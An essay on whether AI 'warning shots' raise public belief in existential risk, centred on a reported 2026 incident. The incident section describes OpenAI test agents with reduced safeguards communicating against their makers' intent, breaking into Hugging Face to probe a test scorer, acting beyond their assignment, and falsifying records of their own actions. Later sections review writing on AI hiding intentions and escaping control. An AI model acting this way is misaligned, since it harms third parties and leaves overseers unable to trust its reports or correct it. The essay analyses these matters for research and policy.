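# Do AI warning shots make existential risk feel real to the public?

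## What a warning shot is and what it is supposed to change

An AI warning shot is an incident, short of catastrophe, that observers could take as evidence of a larger danger of the same kind. That danger is usually existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Because there are no past cases of human extinction to learn from, many people who work on AI safety have expected the public to become convinced of the danger, if at all, through smaller events that it can see and survive. Such an event arguably happened in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Whether an event like that makes extinction feel like a real possibility to people outside the field is a separate question, and harder to answer.

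An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, whether or not anyone draws a conclusion from it. Such incidents are common. The AI Incident Database, a public archive whose editors review submissions by hand, uses much the same definition. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the database's totals as 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, compared with fewer than 100 a year until 2022. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, has a narrower definition in *Name it to tame it*, which requires actual harm for an incident and calls an event that is only potentially harmful a "hazard". Its automated monitor nevertheless covers more of the news, and logged 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. These totals depend partly on media attention. Stanford HAI notes that the database leans towards English-language media and well-publicised cases,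 so some of the 55 per cent rise from 2024 to 2025 may reflect journalists' growing interest in AI.

Few people would see most of this as a warning of human extinction. The examples Stanford HAI highlights from 2025 are a chatbot producing antisemitic posts, romance scams using deepfakes of a Chinese actor, and fake websites impersonating a bankrupt fabric retailer.

Writers differ on how much the definition of a warning shot should include its effect on what people believe. *Warning shot*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, defines the term as a global catastrophe that reduces existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. The Hugging Face break-in falls far short of that, since it killed nobody. The definition also assumes that warning shots change minds, because an event that changed none would not qualify. The entry uses "warning sign"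 for any event that raises concern and "fire alarm" for one that creates common knowledge of an existential risk, but notes that people use all these terms interchangeably. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the race to build human-level AI, uses a simpler definition, "limited, sub-existential disaster". For a study of public belief, it seems best to leave the effect out of the definition and require only that observers *could* take the event as evidence of the risk.

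A warning shot can be evidence of misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, or of loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who cannot stop or correct them. Specialists have not settled on a definition of loss of control, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) documents. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "loss of control scenario" for cases with no clear path to regaining control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses similarly strict wording to limit the term to catastrophic and existential cases. On the strict reading, the Hugging Face break-in does not count, because OpenAI shut the agents down within days of noticing them. A looser definition is more useful here, because there can be a warning shot about loss of control only if the term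 also covers small, recoverable cases.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 the company announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Its staff did not know which model was behind the intrusion. They referred to an "attacker" and reported the incident to law enforcement. News readers that week would have taken it for misuse.

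OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on its own network on 19 July, and its staff linked this to Hugging Face a day later. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability, for which it had reduced their safeguards. Two fuller accounts followed on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and for the world, and stressed that no human had directed the agents' actions. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, published the other account.

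*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many were trying to get a passing score on test problems that, by mistake, had no solution. OpenAI had said in July that the models were after the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the automated scorer worked. Agents joined in even though they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, they had made small falsifications in the record of their own actions.

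These are probably the best figures anyone outside OpenAI will get, but they have limits. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment, though they accepted free use of its models worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the period under study and could redact non-public information. Because the transcripts were so long, the team used AI agents to read much of them, and it describes those agents as often unreliable. The investigation did not cover earlier misbehaviour during training or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems by the agents under study.

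People drew quite different conclusions from the incident. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, it felt to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She doubted that another warning so clear would come in time. The incident upset definite expectations she had held. As late as February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had written that behaviours relevant to loss of control had appeared only in rudimentary form, in laboratories. Most of the public had no such expectations, so the news may not surprise them in the same way.

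Press coverage offered other readings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasized signals that OpenAI had missed, which makes the company's carelessness the main issue. Fortune (2026) had earlier described software that was just completing a task, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". A commenter on Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI had not simply disconnected the test machines from the internet. These readers differ on attribution, the technical term for what a person takes to be the cause of an incident, whether the AI, its user or the company. Someone who blames poor security will want better security, and may never consider the risk of extinction.

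### Four changes and how to measure them

The idea that warning shots make existential risk "feel real" combines several changes in risk perception, which is a person's judgement of how likely, severe and worrying a danger is. An incident may make the danger seem more concrete, familiar or personally relevant. For it to raise concern about extinction, people's concern about the incident must also spread to that larger risk, a further step called spillover.

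Concreteness is how easily a person can picture the danger in detail. The best test is probably to ask people to describe, step by step, how an AI system could escape its makers' control. Researchers can then count the specific actors, actions and steps in answers given before and after an incident. Asking people to rate how clearly they can picture the danger is easier, but people can feel sure they have a clear picture and still be unable to describe it.

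Familiarity is how much a person has already encountered the danger or something like it. A survey could ask, "Have you heard of a real case in which an AI system did something its makers had tried to prevent?" A follow-up asking which case would catch people who said yes out of politeness. The word "real" matters because people already know the story from films. Under Hugging Face's first announcement, one reader wrote that this was literally the plot of *Terminator 2*, and another replied that it was *Terminator 3*. An incident can only add that some form of the story has now happened outside a film. For some people, the resemblance might even make the incident less convincing.

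Personal relevance is how much a person expects the danger to affect them or those close to them. A survey can measure it by asking, "How likely is AI to do serious harm to you or someone close to you in the next ten years?" and then asking the same question about people in the country at large. If only the second answer rises after an incident, the incident has made the danger more believable but not more personally relevant.

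Spillover occurs when an incident that was not catastrophic raises concern about catastrophe. It requires people to infer a larger danger from the incident. Another commenter on Hugging Face did this by asking what else an AI could do if it was smart enough for this, and whether it would just get smarter. Hugging Face is a website for developers, so its commenters are hardly a sample of the public. To detect the same inference in a survey, researchers need to ask about extinction itself, in identical words before and after the event.

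*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is an example of such a measurement. It surveyed 89 people who attended an event at Harvard in March 2026 on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 per cent before the event to 70 per cent after it. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent. Among those who knew little about the topic beforehand, 60 per cent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, while among self-described experts nobody raised it and 20 per cent lowered it. The design is a good model, especially in how it splits respondents by prior knowledge. But the result is weak evidence about the effect of incidents, because the respondents had chosen to attend and began with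 very high estimates. The event was also about extinction from the start, so the survey didn't test whether concern about an incident spreads to extinction risk.

Researchers also cannot schedule an incident, so they need either a panel of people they already survey regularly or an experiment that randomly assigns people to read about the incident or not. Spillover is the change in the extinction estimate among people who learned of the incident, minus the change among people who did not. Researchers should also ask a narrower question, such as how likely a serious AI-run cyberattack is. Suppose people put that chance at 30 per cent before an incident and 50 per cent after it, while their estimate for extinction stays at 5 per cent. They would have learned something from the incident, but there would be no spillover.

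An incident can also change the salience of AI and support for regulating it, but neither is the same as belief in existential risk. Salience is how prominent an issue is in people's minds compared with other issues. Pollsters usually measure it by asking for the most important problem facing the country, and AI could climb that list because of jobs or electricity bills. Support for regulation is a view about what governments should do, which pollsters measure by asking people about a specific rule. It can rise for reasons unrelated to extinction. It can also stay flat when fear rises, if people think that rules would not work or that other countries would ignore them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a similar gap among AI developers, in which a warning shot leads them to expect more damage from a catastrophe but hardly changes the pressure to deploy first. Developers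 in a race are in a different position from the public, but the model shows that people can change their beliefs about a risk without changing what they do.

### Two cases for comparison

On 26 August 2025 Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. The suit alleges that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT validated and encouraged his suicide plans and helped him with them, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement from the family's lawyers. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of the complaint, Adam began using the chatbot for schoolwork, and over months and thousands of interactions it became his "closest confidant". The claims are wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family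 of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI published a post on safeguards it hoped to improve the day the suit was filed. No court had yet tested the allegations, which concern the design of a consumer product in everyday use and have little to do with loss of control.

The other case is misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by hackers it linked to the Chinese state. The hackers used Anthropic's coding tool, and an AI agent carried out most of the operation by itself. Anthropic argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also make it crucial for defence, so it took the attack partly as a reason to keep building such models.

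The table grades how far each case could bring about each change. The grades are the author's judgement, based on the facts of the cases and not on survey data.

| Case | Concreteness | Familiarity | Personal relevance | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in (2026) | Medium: a clear story in a technical setting | Medium: a real instance of a film plot | Low: the victim was a company for developers | Medium: the danger is of the same kind |
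| Raine lawsuit (2025) | High: one boy and one chatbot | High: the product is in many homes | High: a parent can imagine it | Low: no AI system escaped anyone's control |
| Espionage campaign (2025) | Low: few visible victims | Low: state hacking was old news | Low: spies seldom target ordinary people | Low: the hackers draw the blame |

The spillover grade for Hugging Face is the least certain of the twelve. It assumes people know that the agents belonged to OpenAI and that nobody had told them to attack. Someone who stopped following the story on 16 July would remember an attack by unknown hackers. A person who followed it to the end would also have learned that both companies caught the agents and that OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, and could just as easily conclude that such incidents get caught in time.

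## What AI safety writers have predicted about public reactions

Most of what AI safety writers have predicted about warning shots predates the Hugging Face break-in, and much of it concerns researchers, companies or governments, so readers often have to infer what it implies for the public. The oldest item on the EA Forum's reading list on warning shots is a 2015 essay by Nick Beckstead on global catastrophes. The first with "warning shot" in its title is a question about AI that Daniel Kokotajlo posted to the AI Alignment Forum in March 2020. By then, writers had been debating people's likely reactions for more than two years under a different metaphor.

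### The missing fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky opened that debate in October 2017 with *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Five out of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky argues that each person tries to look calm while checking the others, who look calm for the same reason. A fire alarm solves this by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

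Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted in 2017 that there would be no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across intellectual work, because people would always be able to explain away signs that it was close. He wrote little about the general public, but he expected any widespread panic to be a coincidence, set off by something like a Hollywood film and focused on fairly trivial dangers. Under what he called the law of continued failure, an institution careless enough to let an obvious disaster happen will not become competent because of it.

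Yudkowsky was thinking of technical milestones, such as a program beating the best human players at Go, as possible signs that AGI was near. An incident is different, since a break-in can alarm someone who has no view on when AGI will arrive. Still, the disagreement over what the Hugging Face break-in meant fits his account quite well.

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, agreed that people suppress caution when others are watching, but doubted that fire alarms prevent this. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. She suspected that alarms mostly help by waking people, or because someone in authority insists that everyone leave. She also thought that people rarely need a single decisive signal. For example, someone asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another person goes to look,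 and concern rises or falls as they compare impressions. Her historical examples include the ozone hole, where small groups of scientists were worried well before the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed their hypothesis in 1976 and countries began to ban the chemicals responsible.

If Grace is right, an incident like the Hugging Face one can matter without convincing everyone at once. A worried person can cite it instead of their own anxiety, which makes raising the subject a little less embarrassing. Grace also described a worse possibility, in which a fear becomes associated with one political side, so that half the population is embarrassed to express it and the other half is embarrassed not to. She thought this had happened with climate change. An incident could then deepen the concern of people who were already worried without changing anyone else's mind.

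One reader of Grace's essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, accepted that alarms are rare and thought this made things worse. The reader argued that ways of creating common knowledge take a lot of resources to set up, so nobody should expect one to exist for a risk that nobody has put resources into. Grace and Yudkowsky are perhaps closer than they seem, since both expect embarrassment to slow people down and they differ mainly on whether ordinary conversation can overcome it in time.

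### Whether failures would be visible, and what people would infer

Kokotajlo's question shifted attention from technical milestones to failures. The discussion around it started from a demanding standard, under which a warning shot had to change the minds of more than half of the relevant people, mainly governments and AI researchers, who were then sceptical. Some participants thought such an event unlikely because only systems within a narrow range of ability could produce it. In their view, a weaker system could not do enough damage to frighten anyone, and a stronger one would either succeed or wait until it could.

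Others replied that the standard was so high that even COVID-19 would probably fail it as a warning about worse pandemics. They expected a long run of smaller failures, such as AI employees embezzling money, AI assistants threatening their users and AI soldiers deserting, which would convince most people that there was a serious problem. But engineers would gradually remove those failures, and might be left with only the systems patient enough to hide their intentions. The earlier failures' value as a warning would depend on how willing people were to generalise from them. Neither side had evidence about that willingness, which is measured by spillover.

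Joseph Carlsmith devoted a section to warning shots in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report he first circulated in 2021. He uses the term for cases in which people catch and correct a fairly weak AI system that is trying to gain power its makers did not intend it to have, for instance by lying, breaking out of a contained environment or getting unauthorised access to resources. These cases are much milder than disasters, and researchers might even provoke such behaviour on purpose. The Hugging Face break-in fits this description closely. Carlsmith valued these events as "tangible evidence" and wanted them to come early, while there was still time to understand them.

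Carlsmith thought it overoptimistic to rely on warning shots. Developers can recognise a problem without being able to solve it, and a crude fix may conceal it. For example, a system trained not to lie may learn only to avoid the lies its trainers can detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which attempts at gaining power people would notice, so visible incidents may become rarer even if the systems are no safer. And some developers will go ahead regardless, for profit or competitive advantage. Carlsmith compared this with climate change, where more than 30 years had passed since scientists began to agree on the problem.

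Carlsmith's argument is mostly about researchers and companies, but the point about rarer incidents also applies to the public. If several alarming break-ins happened in one year and none in the next two, people with no access to the laboratories would have good reason to think that companies had fixed the problem. On Carlsmith's account, they could be wrong and unable to tell.

Nate Soares argued in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022) that governments probably wouldn't respond well to AI warning shots. He cited their failure to ban risky virus research after COVID-19, a task he considered far easier than restraining the AI industry. His argument hardly mentions the public, so it would still hold if public fear rose sharply. Commenters objected that governments had acted strongly on other threats, sometimes before anything had gone wrong, and cited the Y2K computer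 bug and asteroid tracking. Another commenter thought a proposed $30 billion for US pandemic preparedness had fallen through partly because nobody had built grassroots support for it. If so, public opinion may matter more than Soares allowed, and the episode is weak evidence of what happens when the public does care.

### The wrong lesson from a weaker system

*Will there be warning shots?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any disaster that people survive must therefore come from a much weaker system, and it will invite explanations that have nothing to do with superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that misuse had always been the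 real danger and that they needed to quickly build an AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies could say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

The supplement also predicts that repetition will dull the public's response. By August 2025, when it was written, AI systems had tried to escape or deceive their makers in laboratory tests, and the supplement says the world had reacted with indifference. It expects slightly better attempts to be treated as old news. But it allows that a minor disaster might turn the public against AI, and that politicians who already wanted a ban on superintelligence could use such a disaster to get one, much as members of the US government used the September 11 attacks to justify invading Iraq. A country could then ban superintelligence without most of its people ever having understood the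 danger.

The "wrong lesson" argument plausibly describes what companies would say, but the supplement offers no evidence that the public would believe them. The argument also fits the Hugging Face case less well than a biological attack. There was no human attacker to blame for what OpenAI's agents did, so the most obvious explanation is poor security by the company. That lesson is also not about extinction, but it does not naturally lead people to demand more powerful AI.

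Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, predicts more broadly in *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* that people will respond to AI disasters with confusion, misattribution or indifference unless someone has prepared them. She also thinks it is callous to hope for disasters. In her main example, an AI in charge of intensive care equipment decides to let several thousand patients die. The first hospital blames a power cut, and another blames a faulty software update. By the time investigators establish the cause, many people have settled on an explanation or stopped following the story, and some would rather argue about end-of-life care.

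Elmore argues that a warning shot works only if people quickly recognise it as something they already knew would confirm that AI is dangerous, and if it points to what they should do next. She gives her own reaction to ChatGPT as an example. She had followed debates in linguistics about whether a machine could ever master language, so when she saw one hold a conversation she drew conclusions at once, and within months she had left her field to campaign. Most people who tried ChatGPT did not react this way, which is consistent with her view, but a single example that she chose from her own life cannot show that preparation explains the difference.

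*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that political groups now follow the news through separate algorithmic feeds, so two people might hear about different events as well as interpret the same incident differently.

### Eight conditions for a successful warning shot

In 2026 a group of researchers who favour an immediate halt to the development of more capable AI tried to make these disagreements more precise by listing eight conditions for a warning shot to lead to effective action. Most of the conditions fairly clearly concern either public perception or policy, though the researchers did not group them that way.

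| Condition | What it requires | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible, given what is known now | Whether there is anything to perceive |
| Timely | It happens while prevention is still possible | Policy |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Perception |
| Sudden | Its effects arrive quickly enough for people to experience a moment | Perception |
| Unexpected | It falls outside what observers thought plausible | Perception |
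| Attributed to AI | People believe AI caused it, whether or not it did | Perception |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development | Policy, through public attitudes |
| Response available | A workable policy has advocates ready to push it | Policy |

The researchers graded several kinds of event on the first seven conditions and set aside the last, which depends more on advocates than on the event. They judged that a pandemic created with AI would be visceral, sudden and unexpected. It would be hard to attribute to AI, since scientists often cannot establish where a pandemic came from, let alone whether a chatbot helped create it. It might also come too late, if governments were too busy with the disease to work on AI policy. And because AI would probably help develop treatments, people might want more AI.

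The researchers expected less backlash from their military examples. They thought it unlikely in every case, partly because people may prefer to risk machines in battle instead of soldiers. AI already helps US forces choose targets, but the public has had no clear moment to notice, because much of this is classified and it has arrived in small steps. Footage of armed robots confronting a crowd would be visceral, but police drones that drop tear gas have so far caused only regional outrage, and people might blame the police or the manufacturer instead of the AI developers. AI-written software that made drones far more effective could impress national security officials, but they might respond by buying it.

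The researchers rated attacks on infrastructure as visceral almost by definition. They could draw on two real attacks, though neither involved AI. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021 a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, caused no physical damage but led to petrol queues and panic buying. The researchers inferred that disruption to daily life affects public reaction more than technical sophistication does, which is reasonable, though two cases in different countries cannot establish it. They expected investigators to identify AI's part in future attacks fairly easily, but doubted that the attacks would surprise anyone and thought people would respond by demanding AI for defence.

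Backlash is the only condition that is a problem in every example. On this account, an event could make AI danger vivid to many people and still fail as a warning shot because they conclude that their own side needs better AI. The researchers found it quite plausible that no warning shot would produce an adequate response. However, their grades are judgements not backed by survey data, and because they want a halt now, they have an obvious reason to argue against waiting. The same is true of Elmore, Yudkowsky and Soares.

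The researchers left autonomous rogue AI for later work, so they did not grade the Hugging Face break-in. On the four conditions about perception its results are mixed:

- **Visceral: weak.** Nobody was hurt and no service that ordinary people depend on stopped working. It is closer to the Ukrainian power cuts than to the petrol queues, and milder than either.
- **Sudden: mixed.** The break-in itself was quick, but the public learned of it in instalments over about six weeks, and of the agents' cooperation only in the last.
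- **Unexpected: strong for specialists, doubtful for everyone else.** It surprised Cotra, but people who knew the story from films may have had nothing to revise.
- **Attributed to AI: a pass as worded.** Hugging Face blamed an autonomous AI system from the first day.

The incident meets the attribution condition, but that condition requires only that people think AI was responsible. For the incident to be a warning about loss of control, people also have to know that nobody told the AI to attack, which was not yet public on 16 July.

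The condition of surprise is also hard to reconcile with Elmore's theory, which requires people to already have a worldview that the event can confirm. One of her commenters pointed out that an event that makes too much sense may teach people nothing. Her reaction to ChatGPT suggests that an event can meet both conditions, because she knew in advance what a talking machine would mean but did not expect to meet one so soon. Filmgoers may be less ready to learn from an event than either prepared or uninformed people, because they already have a picture of machines rebelling but no view about what a real case would imply.

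### The argument that no disaster is needed

In another 2026 argument, a campaigner who has followed the subject for more than 15 years says people don't have to see a catastrophe before they act. The campaigner notes that concern has grown steadily without one, and very quickly since the start of 2026. In the campaigner's view, people already care about staying alive but don't pay enough attention to AI or understand the situation. Anything that draws attention can therefore help, including a public statement by experts or an incident as harmless as the Hugging Face one. The campaigner also thinks job losses alone might create the political will to stop AI.

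The last premise is that once politicians realise a single AI incident could kill everyone, themselves included, they should treat AI as they would a possible war with a rival power. The main precedent is nuclear weapons, whose destructive potential governments grasped before anyone had detonated one. People who think that regulation always follows disaster are generalising from dangers that did not threaten politicians, who could wait for a public outcry.

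The argument does not fully support any of its premises. The growth in concern is the campaigner's personal impression, and campaigners tend to meet people who are becoming interested in their subject. The claim about attention is more promising, because researchers can check it. The premise about politicians is partly circular, because it explains how they would act once convinced but not what would convince them. The nuclear precedent is also different for the public. As Yudkowsky noted in his 2017 essay, most of the world learned that atomic weapons existed from the headlines about Hiroshima. Ordinary people therefore got a demonstration before they could form a view, though governments may not have needed one.

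A commenter objected that the argument treats belief as a matter of logic. Most people's beliefs are largely emotional, the commenter wrote, and change when something visceral happens, seldom through history or abstract predictions. The commenter did not think the experience had to be real, and suggested that detailed scenarios, videos or even a video game might be enough. The campaigner, by contrast, expects people to become worried once they notice and understand the danger, while the commenter expects many of them to understand it fully and feel nothing.

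### What would count against each prediction

Several of these predictions are specific enough to fail. The table gives a result that would embarrass each one.

| Prediction about the public | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: no sign will make it socially safe to worry | After one incident, most people say that most others are now worried too, and go on saying so |
| Grace: concern builds gradually through evidence and discussion | Concern stays flat through many incidents, or appears almost entirely after one |
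| *Will there be warning shots?*: people draw the wrong lesson | Asked in their own words what the incident showed, most people mention the danger of more capable AI |
| *Will there be warning shots?*: repetition dulls the response | A second incident of similar severity raises concern as much as the first |
| Elmore: only prepared people take an incident as a warning | People with no earlier view of AI risk raise their extinction estimates as much as those who had one |
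| The 2026 campaigner: people lack attention and understanding | People who read and understand an accurate account of a harmless incident become no more worried about extinction |
| The campaigner's critic: beliefs change through visceral experience | A dry account changes beliefs as much as a vivid one with the same facts |

The Harvard survey is only loosely relevant to Elmore's prediction. Newcomers to the topic shifted more, which seems to contradict her, but the event had just prepared them. A fair test would tell unprepared people about an incident without also giving them the argument.

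The predictions of Carlsmith and Soares concern what developers and governments do, so testing them requires other evidence. A commenter on Soares's post linked to a prediction market that gave a 7 per cent chance that a prominent event would lead mainstream AI researchers to take the risk more seriously by 2028. The market's outcome would not be direct evidence about the public, whose beliefs could change earlier, later or not at all.

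## Psychological reasons an incident might make a distant catastrophe feel real

Many of these predictions depend on how people judge dangers they have never experienced. Psychologists have studied this since at least the 1970s, mostly by looking at floods, diseases and nuclear power. Some of their best-known ideas suggest that an AI incident could make catastrophe feel more real. But several of those ideas held up poorly when other researchers retested them, and none of the original work was about AI.

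### Examples that come easily to mind

The most common explanation is the availability heuristic, judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) reports ten studies of it. In one, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter. But words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K third, and 105 of the participants chose first place for most of the letters. Ease of recall is usually a sensible guide, because common things are easier to remember. It misleads people when something else, such as a dramatic story, makes a case memorable.

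The letter study is not a close match for an AI takeover, because nobody can recall past cases of one. At the end of their paper, Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event seems unique, people try to construct a story that leads to it from the present. They then judge how likely the event is by how plausible the story is, or by how hard it was to produce, and if no reasonable story comes to mind they treat the event as impossible or very unlikely. This is probably the best explanation of why concreteness might matter. Someone who could not imagine how software would get out of a test environment can now base the first few steps of a story on what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

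However, Tversky and Kahneman presented this part of the paper as speculation. As evidence, they said many readers must have felt that an accident was more likely after passing an overturned car, or that a malfunction could start a nuclear war after watching a film about such a war. They described the car's effect as temporary. They also thought that a compelling story makes other stories harder to imagine, so a person who pictures AI escaping through a noisy break-in may find it harder to picture a quiet escape.

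In a 1962 study of flood plains, the geographer Robert Kates found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers thought they should worry about. By analogy, an AI incident that killed nobody and ended within days could become many people's idea of the worst that AI can do.

The availability heuristic also leaves open which examples matter. *How Do People Judge Risks* (Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann, 2012) tested this with students in Basel. In the first study, 33 students compared every pair of 24 cancers and chose the one that kills more people in Switzerland each year. They also reported how many people they knew who had died of each cancer, and rated each cancer on characteristics linked to dread. Where both measures predicted an answer, remembered deaths matched 74 per cent of the students' choices and dread matched 54 per cent, little better than chance.

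The second study covered 41 causes of death and asked 85 students separately about deaths they remembered from news, films and novels. These media deaths had no detectable effect on the students' estimates once the researchers accounted for dread and for deaths among people the students knew. On average, the students remembered 126 flood deaths from the media and almost no diabetes deaths, yet their median estimates for yearly deaths in Switzerland were 15 from floods and 120 from diabetes. Homicide was a partial exception. The students remembered many homicides from the media but no asthma deaths, and they gave the two causes the same median estimate, although asthma kills more than twice as many people.

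This is a problem for the warning-shot argument, because nearly everyone learns about AI incidents from the media. But the study does not settle the matter, because the students in it were young and mostly women, and they were estimating the death tolls of familiar dangers. Nobody knows someone who died in an AI takeover, so people have to judge that risk in another way. When the students couldn't judge a risk from cases among people they knew, many seem to have relied on their feelings. About 35 per cent of the students were best described by a model in which people first compare the deaths they remember and use dread only if that gives no answer.

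The role of personal cases is also less certain than these figures suggest. Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, found that a rival explanation fitted people's choices about equally well: people keep a rough running record of how often things happen, and their estimates drift towards the average. Pachur and colleagues did not vary what the students remembered, so their results could not rule this out. In a later experiment with 143 people, those asked to think of more deaths in their own circle gave higher estimates of mortality. This makes it more likely that recall has some causal effect on estimates, at least when the deaths are of people they know.

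### Risk as a feeling

People can also accept that a danger is likely and feel nothing, or be terrified of something they know to be rare. In *Risk as Feelings* (2001), George Loewenstein and three colleagues argued that emotional reactions to a risk often diverge from a person's own estimate of it, and that when they do, the person often acts on the emotion. They also argued that feelings depend heavily on how vividly someone can imagine the outcome and much less on its probability.

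If they are right, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent could keep that estimate after an incident but find it frightening for the first time. A survey that measured only the estimate would record no change. The theory also fits the complaint of the commenter described earlier, who expected many people to fully understand the danger of AI and still not be moved by it.

When Pachur and colleagues asked students in Basel how much the government should spend to prevent a single death from each cause, dread predicted the answers about as well as remembered deaths did. The same was true when the students judged which of two causes carried the higher risk of dying. These results give some support to the idea that feelings matter more when people judge how bad or threatening something is than when they judge how often it happens.

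It is harder to show that the feelings come first. *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* summarises work by the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg, who found in three Swedish surveys that negative emotions were the strongest predictors of perceived risk. But Sjöberg insisted on separating people's worry from the properties of the hazard itself. A single survey cannot show whether people think AI is dangerous because it worries them, or worry because they have concluded that it is dangerous.

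People's fear may also not reflect how much worse extinction is than an accident. *The Risks We Dread* (Galesic and Garcia-Retamero, 2012) reports nine experiments comparing people's fear of risks that would kill different numbers of people. Participants were more afraid of a risk that could kill 100 people than of one that could kill 10, but no more afraid of one that could kill 1,000 than of one that could kill 100. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero suggest that people are especially sensitive to losing a group about as large as their circle of regular contacts, which seldom exceeds 100 people.

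Extinction is so much larger than 1,000 deaths that we can't extrapolate with confidence. But if fear levels off this early, people might dread an AI disaster in one town about as much as human extinction. An incident could then make people more afraid of AI in general without making them more concerned about extinction.

### Why familiarity can cut both ways

Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987), a standard work on how the public sees technology, complicates the argument that familiarity makes a danger feel real. Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate many hazards on a long list of characteristics, and found that most of the ratings reflected two broader qualities. The first, "dread risk", is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. The second, "unknown risk", is high for hazards that seem new, hard to observe, slow to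 show their effects and poorly understood by science.

Dread was the better predictor of how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. It can easily outweigh the number of deaths in these judgments. Pachur and colleagues describe a 1979 study by Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein in which people rated nuclear power the riskiest of the hazards, even though they estimated that it caused the fewest deaths per year.

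Slovic also thought that accidents differ in "signal value", or how much people take them as a sign of what may come next. A train crash can kill many people without causing wider alarm, because people believe they understand trains. A small accident in a system they don't understand can alarm them far more, since it suggests worse accidents may follow. This is close to a definition of a warning shot, and is the most direct psychological support for the idea. It implies that an AI incident could matter a great deal without killing anyone, if people see it as a sign that nobody really understands the technology.

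However, each incident also makes the danger less new. In Slovic's scheme, a known risk tends to frighten people less, and people give less weight to accidents in systems they feel they understand. So the first widely reported escape by an AI system might have high signal value and the tenth very little, even if the tenth did more damage. This would produce the indifference to repeated incidents that *Will there be warning shots?* predicts. Everyday use could have a similar effect, because someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every evening may feel they know what AI is like.

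Whether an incident makes AI seem better or less well understood depends largely on what people remember about it. The Hugging Face break-in showed that AI agents sometimes get out and engineers shut them down. If that is the main lesson people take from it, the danger moves towards the known end of Slovic's scale. But 1,200 agents also found a way to communicate that their makers had not intended, and people who remember that may feel they understand AI less well than before.

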